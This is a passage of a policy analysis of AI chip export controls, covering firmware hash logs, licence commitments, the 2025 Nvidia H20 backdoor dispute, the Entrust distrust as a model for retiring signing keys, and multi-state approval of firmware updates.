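Operators could learn more by planting harmless faults. If monitors caught unlogged test signatures but missed an altered build that the usual staff had signed and logged, the result would support the distinction that SolarWinds suggests. If a team rebuilding the firmware caught the change within a day, signers would have good reason to pay for rebuilding as well as a log.

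## Whether firmware and licence records can be made public

Outsiders can search for improper signatures only in records they can read. Publishing website certificates raises little difficulty, because a website already shows its certificate to every visitor. A public record of chip licences could show rivals where expensive computers are and how much they run, and readable firmware could help competitors and attackers. But a foreign buyer who cannot read the firmware cannot rule out a hidden function in it.

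### What a full record would reveal

A licence in Petrie's design identifies a chip but not its owner. This gives the owner little privacy, because anyone who learns which device IDs a company bought, perhaps from a delivery note, can track those chips in the log for as long as they run.

Licence dates show how much an owner uses its chips. If a licence covers seven days of running time, a chip that needs a new one every fourteen days has been on half the time. If 20,000 chips with neighbouring IDs receive their first licences on the same morning, a rival can guess that someone has opened a data centre, and how big it is.

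A recent release of American export permits suggests that the approval files behind the licences would reveal more. In November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published permit data for AI chips bound for China. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the government approved 879,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The data also list suppliers separately, and Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, gives 24,780 Nvidia chips and 75,000 AMD chips for the ride-hailing company DiDi. A competitor could see from the data how much computing power each company hoped to buy, and from whom.

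The permit figures overstate what China received, because some approved orders had not shipped and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the H200, the model its permits covered. A licence log would better reflect the chips in use, because a chip needs new licences only while somebody runs it, but that also makes the log more sensitive.

If firmware is published in readable form, competitors can learn how its maker manages power and memory, and attackers can find bugs in it. Attackers can also compare a new version with the old one, find the bug it fixes and exploit that bug on chips that still run the old version. If the record also included each chip's attestations, attackers could see which chips those are.

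### The H20 dispute

China's 2025 dispute with Nvidia shows how secrecy can hurt a seller. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to comply with American limits on exports to China. The United States blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator told Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks" and submit supporting documents.

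The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. It did not name the experts (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). It also pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. By then, those calls included the Chip Security Act.

Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors that would give anyone remote access or control. In its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argued that chips should never have them, because hackers could exploit any built-in control. It cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. The post recommends "independent validation" as part of good security, but contains no test report, firmware or hash that a Chinese buyer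 could check.

Within two weeks of the summons, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Beijing had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government and national security work.

Neither the accusation nor the denial gave buyers evidence about the chip. Even if the denial was true, Nvidia could add a hidden function in its next signed update. A public log of firmware hashes would have shown each update and let Chinese customers check that they all had the same one. But Nvidia designed the H20 for China, so they could not have compared its firmware with copies sold elsewhere, and comparing their own copies would not have revealed a function hidden in every H20. They would have needed readable firmware to look for one, and they would also have needed to examine the hardware to rule out a back door in the circuits.

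Readable firmware would have removed one reason to refuse the H20, but it might not have saved the sales, because it would not have changed Beijing's wish to promote Chinese chips. That wish is part of why Beijing has been slow to approve purchases of the later H200, according to *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Business Times.

### Hashes and commitments

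Signers can make their firmware and licence records partly public. The designs below use standard cryptography, but no authority yet issues the licences they would apply to, so the case for them rests on reasoning rather than experience.

For firmware, the signer can publish a hash of each image instead of the image itself. An image contains too much unknown code for anyone to guess it from the hash, so the log exposes no trade secrets or bugs. An attacker could learn a little from the timing, since a release two days after the last one suggests an urgent fix, but would not learn where the flaw was.

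A plain hash does not hide which chip a licence is for, because there are few enough chips to try them all. Suppose the maker has sold ten million chips and a rival has the list of serial numbers. The rival can hash every number and look for a match with the log entry, which takes 0.01 seconds at a billion guesses a second. Hashing the licence number along with the serial number barely helps. If licence numbers run from 1 to 500, there are five billion combinations, which take five seconds to try.

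A commitment prevents this by mixing in a secret random value. The signer chooses a fresh value *r* for each licence and publishes

*c* = *H*(*r*, *d*, *n*),

where *d* is the device ID and *n* is the licence number. If *r* is 128 bits long, it has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values. Even a rival who had guessed the right chip and licence number would need around 10<sup>22</sup> years to try them all at the same speed. The owner receives *r* with the licence, so it can recompute *c* in an instant and find its own entry.

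The signer cannot later claim that *c* stands for a different chip and licence number, because nobody can feasibly find another pair that produces the same *c*. The allowance can stay readable next to the commitment, since a standard allowance doesn't identify anyone and monitors need to see any abnormal one.

A small design mistake could undo the protection. If *r* were only 20 bits long, a rival could try every value with every serial number in under three hours. If the signer used the same *r* for every licence, any owner could pass it on, and the search would again take a fraction of a second. If the signer signed the bare licence and logged that signature, a rival could write out a licence for each serial number and test the signature against it. At 100,000 tests a second, checking ten million chips would take 100 seconds for each licence number tried. The signer should therefore sign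 *c* and the allowance, and the chip should recompute *c* before it checks the signature.

Commitments would also stop a company from spotting a licence for one of its stolen chips, because it would not know that licence's *r*. One solution is to give the chip, its owner and the signer a shared secret, and to have the chip reject any licence whose *r* is not derived from that secret and the licence number. The owner can then compute the commitments for the chip's next few licences and search the log for them.

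### What volume and timing still show

Readers of a committed log can still count the entries. If the daily number rose from 143,000 (a million chips with weekly licences) to 150,000, anyone could infer that roughly 49,000 more chips were running. A burst of 20,000 entries in one hour would suggest a new data centre, although readers could not tell from the log whose it was.

The signer could hide the hour of each entry by publishing a week's entries together. To hide the total number of licences, it would have to add dummy entries that license no chip. But dummies would weaken the comparison of the HSM's signatures, the log and the approvals, because an employee could pass off a real licence as a dummy. To guard against this, the signer could wait a few months and then reveal what went into each dummy, proving that no real chip could have used it. The public would then also learn the true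 total.

### Delayed and restricted access

The signer can publish a cryptographic commitment to an entry immediately and the full entry later. Readers can then check the entry against the commitment, so the signer cannot change the entry in the meantime without being detected.

How long to delay publication depends on what the record would reveal. If it would reveal a firmware bug, most owners need time to install the fix first. Apple's promise to publish its server software within 90 days is a possible model. A list of who owns which chips stays sensitive for much longer, because a data centre may use the same chips for years. Delay also makes licence records less useful for enforcement, because a bad week-long licence would usually have expired long before the public saw it.

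Restricted access lets selected inspectors read everything at once, and American export law works roughly this way. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, the government withholds permits and applications from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. The congressional committees responsible for the subject can request them, but can publish confidential submissions only if the full committee finds that keeping them secret is against the national interest. A related provision, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, lists what a report to Congress must contain, including the applicant, the item, the end user and its location, the estimated value and the decision. The report must also give the date, place and result of each check on how a buyer used the goods.

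A licence signer could give inspectors the same details along with each *r*, and the inspectors would recompute every commitment and compare the results with the log. If the signer withheld an embarrassing file, its log entry would have no match. Ordinary permit records lack this safeguard. But a Chinese buyer would find a report by American inspectors little more convincing than Nvidia's denial, so the buyer's country would want to choose some of the inspectors.

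Arms exports offer another compromise. According to eCFR, the online edition of American federal regulations, the law keeps most information about arms permits confidential. But officials may not withhold the countries involved or the types and quantities of arms unless someone determines that releasing them would harm the national interest. A chip regulator could likewise publish monthly totals for each country and chip model.

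| Design | Hidden from the public | What outsiders can check | What outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware hash | The code | Whether customers have the same file | What the file does |
| Licence commitment | The chip and its owner | Number, timing and allowances; owners can find their own entries | Who received a licence |
| Full entry after a delay | Recent activity | Everything in the entry, but late | A licence still in use |
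| Totals by country and model | Individual buyers | Broad changes in policy | Any single approval |
| Full entries for inspectors | Whatever the inspectors leave out | The inspectors' conclusions | How carefully they looked |

### Whether the recipient was entitled to a licence

Hiding names makes it much harder for outsiders to judge whether a recipient should have had a licence. The New York Times investigation depended on names. Its reporters learned that the United States had cleared a Chinese company called New Matrix to build Nvidia chips into servers. They visited its Beijing address and found an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. Corporate records linked two of its main owners to companies connected with Wise Road, a private equity firm the United States had put on a trade blacklist in 2024. The office of another approved company, Maginfra, also appeared deserted.

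Readers couldn't pick out a licence for New Matrix in either a committed log, where it would look like any other, or national totals, where it would be part of the figure for China.

More cryptography would only partly help. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. A regulator could attach one to each entry to prove that the recipient was not on the blacklist. But a company can be absent from the blacklist while its owners have close ties to a firm that is on it, and the proof would give no one a reason to inspect the company's office.

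Publishing names has limits too, because the owner of a chip may rent it to someone else. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) reports that Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia, so a record of owners there could leave out many users. In mid-November the American government began requiring overseas data centres that serve customers in certain countries to identify their end users. Inspectors of a licence scheme would also need to know who the end users are.

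Agencies argue that publication can mislead. In 2021 a congressional committee released data on permits to supply the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau objected that "an arbitrary snapshot in time risks politicizing the licensing process", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*. It added that the permits alone were not enough to judge its policy or show what the companies had received. The unshipped orders in the 2026 data support this second point. The snapshot objection is a weaker argument for secrecy, because the bureau could regularly publish figures that include shipments.

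### Public rules and private records

Some designers of chip controls want outsiders to be able to inspect the rules that a chip enforces. In *flexHEG*, a talk on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Dalrymple (2025) describes a security processor that would check an AI chip's work against rules that authorised parties can update. He wants those rules to be "public to a certain extent". He says they could include confidential data for evaluations, but the authorities should have no "secret lever" for shutting down an owner's work. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, an overview that Dalrymple co-wrote, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) say the design itself must be "fully open source and auditable" so that rival states can trust it.

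Publishing firmware and licence records conflicts less with agencies' need for confidentiality than it might seem. Dalrymple wants the hardware to protect owners from covert surveillance, and Petrie and colleagues want states to prove claims about their AI work without revealing its details. They warn that extensive transparency could harm national security and speed up technology transfer between rivals. Neither proposal calls for a public list of who owns which chips. A regulator could publish its licensing rules and the code that enforces them while keeping applicants' names confidential.

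Firmware is harder to make public. Petrie and colleagues would put the rules in a separate open-source processor, which might let a chip maker keep much of its other code secret. In the simpler licensing design, the licence check is part of the maker's own firmware. Publishing only the check would not reassure a foreign buyer, because a hidden function could be elsewhere in the file. The maker would have to publish all of the firmware, let the buyer's experts read it in confidence, or accept that some buyers will not trust it.

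Discretionary decisions are also hard for outsiders to check. A published rule such as "no licences for companies on the blacklist" lets outsiders predict most outcomes. But if officials can also refuse anyone on national security grounds, reading the rule doesn't tell outsiders whether officials applied it fairly. Petrie and colleagues count operating licences among discretionary mechanisms, and say that these mechanisms should ideally be verifiable.

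Publishing rules can also be less useful when the rules change quickly. Dalrymple suggests that authorities might update them as often as every ten minutes so that they can respond to an AI emergency. Nobody could study a new rule properly in that time. Authorities could instead publish emergency rules in advance and use the fast updates only to switch them on or off. Dalrymple also wants updates to be able to rule out some future policies permanently, which would protect owners without requiring them to read every change.

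### What a trial could show

Much of this disagreement is about quantities nobody has measured, such as how much a committed log reveals and how many bad approvals outsiders miss when they can't see names. Baker and colleagues list pilot programmes and red teaming among the work that AI verification still needs. A pilot with about a thousand chips, owned by several volunteer companies, could measure both quantities.

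To measure how much the the public log reveals, the organisers would give it to a red team and ask them to work out how many chips each company owned and when it started a large job. The log would begin with bare commitments published once a week, and the organisers would then add exact times, countries and chip models one at a time. If the red team could identify a company only after the exact times appeared, the signer could withhold the times and publish the rest.

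To measure how many more violations go unnoticed when names are secret, the organisers would plant, say, 30 licences for invented companies that broke the rules, some with an empty office at their listed address. One group of outsiders would see the recipients' names, a second would see only commitments, and a team of inspectors would read the full files in confidence. If the outsiders with names found 18 of the 30 and the inspectors found 17, publishing names would have added little. If the inspectors found only five, keeping the names secret would seem to let many violations go unnoticed. The organisers should give each group the same number of working hours, because outsiders may find more than inspectors simply by spending longer on each company.

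For firmware, the organisers could record how many days passed before 95% of the chips had installed a fix, and use that to set the delay before publication. They could also plant a harmless hidden function in the firmware and invite a laboratory chosen by a foreign buyer to read the code in a secure room. If the laboratory found the function, confidential access might satisfy some buyers without giving the code to competitors.

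Volunteers would probably behave better than smugglers, and a red team might have fewer outside sources than an intelligence agency. A trial that found no leaks would therefore be weaker evidence than one that found some. Neither result could show whether a government with its own chip industry to promote would accept the laboratory's findings.

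## Who can act on a finding, and whether a government signer would comply

Exposing a bad signature deters a signer only if someone can impose a consequence. On the web, browser makers can do this by refusing a certificate authority's (CA's) certificates, and websites can then buy from another CA. AI chips have no obvious counterpart to browser makers. A chip maker writes the code that checks its own signatures, and a government that signs licences may not answer to anyone outside it.

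### How browsers removed Entrust

Entrust sold website certificates as well as HSMs. On 27 June 2024, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. Google cited six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve, not a stolen key or a forged certificate. Mozilla had asked Entrust for a public report and a plan by 7 June. *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* (Wilson, 2024) concluded that the promises in the report were much like those Entrust had made in 2020 and then broken.

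Chrome's cut-off was the end of 11 November 2024, and Mozilla's was 30 November. Apple's was 15 November for many of Entrust's root keys, according to DigiCert, a competing CA.

Chrome accepts an Entrust certificate only if at least one log's signed promise to add it is dated no later than the cut-off. A shop that bought a certificate on 10 November with the longest permitted life, 398 days, could use it until 13 December 2025 and then switch to another CA. A certificate logged on 12 November would produce a full-page warning. Entrust could not avoid the rule by backdating certificates, as WoSign had done, because the logs supply the dates. Once all the old certificates have expired, Chrome can delete the root key.

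This method makes removal much less disruptive. Closure's *How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* (2025) explains that browsers used to need longer and more complicated plans to remove larger CAs. It reports that Entrust's removal, unlike Symantec's, caused no unexpected warnings. A browser maker can therefore credibly threaten to remove even a large CA. Chrome set a similar cut-off for Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, according to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025). In 2026 another CA, Firmaprofesional, accepted a cut-off of 30 September for one group of its certificates instead of asking for an exemption.

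Entrust stayed in the business by arranging to vet customers for SSL.com, which would check who controlled each website and issue the certificates. A chip signer that lost its key could likewise keep reviewing applications while another body signed the licences.

### A cut-off date for firmware

A chip that requires proof of logging could follow a similar rule. It would accept firmware signed with the old key only if that firmware was logged before the cut-off, and would require a new key for anything logged later.

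The chip could enforce the cut-off without a clock. Suppose the log holds 60 firmware entries at the cut-off. The rule could store the 32-byte root hash of that 60-entry tree. The chip would then accept old-key firmware only with an inclusion proof that leads to the stored hash. Neither the maker nor a thief could add a 61st entry to that tree.

After a theft, the cut-off can be a date in the past, as Closure suggests for certificates. If the thief copied the key when the log had 58 entries, the rule would store the root of the 58-entry tree. The maker would re-sign its two later releases with the new key. If nobody knew when the theft happened, the maker would have to choose an earlier cut-off and re-sign more releases.

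The maker would still have to raise the rollback counter to block flawed versions from before the cut-off. The rule also has to reach the chip through an update. Most copies of Chrome update themselves, but a chip smuggler would skip the update.

Older chips that check only a signature could not apply the rule. Much of the software outside browsers had this problem with Entrust. *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* (Ayer, 2024) explains that many programs use lists of trusted CAs copied from Mozilla's, and the usual file format has no standard place for a cut-off date. Some suppliers of these lists kept Entrust without the date, so programs would keep accepting its new certificates. Others deleted Entrust, so programs would reject old certificates that should still have worked. The maker of an older chip would likewise have to trust either everything the old key signs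 or none of it.

### Who could do the browser's job

If the chip maker is the signer, it would have to write the rule that retires its own key. A regulator could order this only if it had the legal power. The Chip Security Act concerns where chips are, so that power would probably have to come from another law.

Large cloud companies could stop buying chips until the maker replaced its key. But switching signers would be harder for a data centre than for a website, which can change certificate authorities in an afternoon, because the data centre would have to replace its chips. Customers have even less power over a licence signer, because their chips stop working if they refuse its licences.

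New chips could let a group replace a signer's key. Petrie and Aarne would allow an authorised update to change the rules for accepting later updates, and Dalrymple wants "a quorum to change the quorum". Suppose a chip recognises five parties: the maker, its home regulator, an association of cloud companies and two foreign regulators. If any four could replace the fifth's key, the maker could not block its own removal. Four parties could also remove an honest one, so the group should have to publish its evidence. The chip could check the evidence of some kinds of misconduct itself, such as two different files whose signatures carry the same number.

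The group would hesitate to use this power if doing so stopped data centres. Suppose a company has 50,000 chips, each earning $3 an hour. The company loses $75,000 if changing the key takes each chip out of service for half an hour, but about $25 million if the chips sit idle for a week while the maker prepares a new key. The maker should therefore create a spare key in advance, store its hash in every new chip, and keep the spare in a different building from the main key.

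Smaller penalties are also necessary, because nobody will replace a key over a late report. Google can remove a CA from Chrome, but it can also require an extra audit or limit which of the CA's certificates Chrome accepts. A chip regulator could add fines, or require an outsider to approve every signature for six months.

### Refusing unlogged firmware or only reporting it

Strict enforcement can punish honest mistakes. Each certificate log covers a limited range of expiry dates, so certificate authorities (CAs) have to start using new logs twice a year. Ayer reported in *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (December 2025) that 16 CAs had mishandled the latest change. Some or all of the main browsers rejected the resulting certificates.

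Most of these CAs had relied on logs that not every browser recognised yet. Through human error, Chrome had given two of Google's new logs a waiting period of 70 days instead of the usual 30. Two of DigiCert's logs were missing from Apple's list. Ayer (2025), *Ongoing CT Logging Mistakes by CAs*, blames the CAs, because Apple and Chrome publish their lists and enough other logs were ready. In the discussion that followed, Rob Stradling was more sympathetic, writing that working out which logs every browser accepts is a hard problem.

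Two CAs also made mistakes copying a log's signed promise into a certificate, which made the promise's signature invalid. Only five of the 16 CAs had fixed their systems when Ayer published his findings, about a week after his first warning. One of the others, SHECA, later reissued certificates for some of its customers.

None of the 16 appears to have been avoiding the logs, since the affected certificates all contained promises from them. So in these cases the strict check blocked only honest CAs. Ayer does not say how many certificates were affected, so we can't tell from his finding how often strict enforcement goes wrong. Google's newer requirement to log certificates before issuing them would not prevent every such failure, because it requires only one log, which may be too new for older browsers to recognise.

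A similar mistake at a chip maker could leave thousands of chips unable to start. The maker could reduce the risk by running the chip's own check on each finished update before releasing it. The chip could also keep its previous firmware and return to it if the new version failed.

Browsers limit the damage in ways that would be dangerous on chips. A copy of Chrome, Firefox or Edge stops requiring proof of logging once it is 70 days out of date. If chips did the same, a smuggler could escape the check by waiting. Chrome also lets a company trust a CA that Google has rejected. Such an override makes sense when a check protects the chip's owner, but it would let the owner bypass a check meant to protect the public from them.

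The alternative is for chips to start unlogged firmware and report it.

| Event | Chip refuses to start | Chip starts and reports |
|---|---|---|
| The maker attaches a faulty proof | The chip returns to its previous firmware, if it kept a copy | Work continues while the maker corrects the file |
| The log stops working | Installed firmware still runs, but new releases wait | New releases continue, and so could forged ones |
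| A thief puts forged firmware on smuggled chips | The chips do not start | The chips work, and the forged firmware can suppress the report |
| A government secretly targets an honest owner | The firmware fails unless someone logs it | The owner may find out, but only after the firmware has run |

Reporting is useful during a trial, when most failures will be mistakes. A maker could collect reports for six months, fix the causes, and then have chips refuse unlogged files. It would need to announce the date of that change in advance and keep to it, because reporting alone would do little against smugglers.

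An urgent security patch does not need an exemption from logging. Software can submit the file and collect countersignatures automatically, but independent review may take weeks, so the maker could log and release the patch at once and have the laboratory review it afterwards. If chips accepted unlogged files marked "urgent", a thief with the signing key could use the same label to avoid logging.

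The system needs some spare capacity to handle log outages. Feisty Duck, a publisher that covers web security, describes a log that issued promises to record certificates with invalid signatures on those promises during an outage. Some certificate authorities put the promises in live certificates without checking them. The best practice is to ask more logs than necessary, so a chip maker that needs six countersignatures should try to get all nine. Outages matter more for weekly licences because chips need new ones so often. If the authority sent each licence three days before the old one expired, chips could keep working through a three-day outage.

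### What a government could order

Suppose a government orders a chip maker to sign firmware for one foreign customer and tell nobody. Suppose also that the auditor, the log operator and three of the nine witnesses are in the same country. That country's law determines what the government could demand of each, but their technical roles show what it would want.

The government would want the auditor to stay silent. An auditor required to publish the three signature counts by a fixed date each quarter could respond by publishing nothing, and outsiders would notice. This warning would fail if the law also let the government order the auditor to publish false counts.

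The government would want the log operator and the three witnesses to create a split view for the targeted chips. If chips require six countersignatures, three dishonest witnesses are enough, as calculated earlier. If one of the three were abroad and refused, the plan would fail.

Putting witnesses in several countries also gives those countries a way to obstruct releases. Suppose three blocs of allied states each run three of the nine witnesses. If chips require six countersignatures, one bloc can create a split view. If they require seven, one bloc can stop every new release by withholding its three countersignatures.

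Suppose each bloc runs *b* of the *n* witnesses and chips require *q* countersignatures. A single bloc cannot create a split view if 2*q* − *n* is greater than *b*, and cannot block a release if *n* − *b* is at least *q*. Both conditions can hold only if *b* is less than a third of *n*. They hold, for example, if four blocs run two witnesses each and chips require six of the eight countersignatures. Two blocs acting together could still create a split view or block a release.

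Foreign witnesses cannot help if the government puts its firmware file in the public log and relies on nobody understanding it. The government could also plant a weakness in the design long before anyone signs a release. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately put subtle weaknesses into two encryption standards. They suggest that rival states design the hardware together and justify each choice in detail, which would make a hidden weakness harder to introduce.

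### Approval by several states, with updates that expire

Witnesses can expose firmware that was signed secretly, but requiring several states to approve each update could stop chips from accepting it. In Aarne and Petrie's version of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), each AI chip's security processor holds the public keys of several "approvers", probably major states or groups of states. Every approver must sign each firmware update, which also contains the rules for the chip's use. One government could not change the rules secretly, because the others would have to sign the same file. The others would still need experts to read the firmware, or they might approve a back door without knowing it.

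Each update also expires after a limited time, for example three months, measured by the device's own clock. If the owner has not installed a newer update by then, the device locks, which would solve the problem of the smuggler who never updates. If the approvers replaced a stolen key on 1 March, firmware approved under the old key would stop working by about 1 June, unless someone extended its life or the smuggler could tamper with the clock.

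If updates expire, one approver could stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next one. Aarne and Petrie worry most about a state that has secretly freed its own chips from the rules, since it could then disable its rivals' chips by refusing. They would let a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the current update.

If extensions are too easy, they can also help a cheat. Suppose all the approvers agree on a stricter update, but one of them secretly extends the old version for a hidden data centre. The chips there would have no way to detect that the update exists. The table shows the choice for five approvers.

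| Signatures needed to extend | Approvers who could secretly keep old rules alive | Approvers who could stop the chips by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

With five approvers, the number needed to grant an extension and the number needed to block one always add up to six, so making one kind of abuse harder makes the other easier. Requiring a majority is a reasonable compromise with five approvers but weaker with three, because any two could threaten to stop the third's chips. If chips accepted an extension only with proof that it had been logged, the other approvers could see it, and a majority would be less able to act in secret.

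Aarne and Petrie also suggest that a device could fall back on a stricter set of basic rules when an update expires, so that small groups of chips could keep working during a dispute. This would greatly reduce the harm from deadlock, but they expect it to be very hard to build into early versions. Until then, approvers could agree on the next update a month before the current one expires, which would leave time for an extension.

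Aarne and Petrie describe a more permissive rule for operating licences, which requires a signature from only one of several major states. A company's chips could then be disabled only if all those states refused to sign. But one state could license a chip that the others wanted to stop. The rule would suit a treaty meant to prevent political shutdowns better than an export-control scheme meant to stop smugglers. Baker and colleagues likewise suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, to prevent abuse.

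### When a state would cheat

A government might break the rules even if it expected others to find out. Aarne and Petrie examine this with a simple model of two powers that have agreed to limit AI development. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. If one side cheats and the other detects it, the agreement collapses and both race to build more powerful AI. The cheat expects to receive

*U* × (1 − *p*) × *w*,

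where *U* is the value of winning the race, *p* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *w* is the chance that the side that cheated first wins it. Cheating does not pay if the result is below 1.

With *U* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.1, a state would keep the agreement as long as its chance of winning was below 74%. If winning were worth 2 instead, the limit would fall to 56%. Quick detection gives a cheating state less of a head start, which lowers *w*, so a monitor who finds a forged signature in a day deters cheating more than an auditor who finds it after nine months.

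The model fits a large, deliberate violation better than a secret order aimed at one company, because it assumes that the other side abandons the agreement whenever it detects cheating. A rival might not give up a valuable agreement over spying on 500 chips. If the government expects only a formal protest, detection will hardly deter it. The agreement would need smaller penalties that other states would be willing to use, such as suspending the offender's right to approve extensions for three months.

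### An agreement and a test

The parties should agree on the consequences of a finding before anyone creates the keys. The agreement would specify who can replace a signer's key, what evidence they need and how many days they have to decide, as well as the smaller penalties. A government signer would also promise not to order auditors or witnesses to make false statements, and would accept that foreign approvers can refuse its updates.

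A pilot with a thousand chips could test whether the procedure works. The organisers would announce that someone had stolen the firmware key, set a cut-off, and measure how long 99% of the chips took to switch to the new key and how many stopped during the change. They would also attach faulty proofs to some updates and shut down the log for three days. If the key change took a day and no chip stopped for more than an hour, the threat to replace a key would be believable. If a tenth of the chips stopped for a week, governments and cloud companies would probably oppose using it.

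To simulate a secret government order, the organisers could instruct the signer, the log operator and all the witnesses in one country to jointly approve a harmless file for a single chip, without telling witnesses elsewhere. The test would show whether the chip rejected the file and whether anyone abroad noticed the attempt, but not how a real government would treat people who disobeyed.

The best evidence of whether a government signer would comply would come from replacing its real key every year, with foreign approvers taking part. Each replacement would confirm that outsiders could still carry out the procedure. If the government cancelled one, buyers and other states would be warned before any dispute over a bad signature began.
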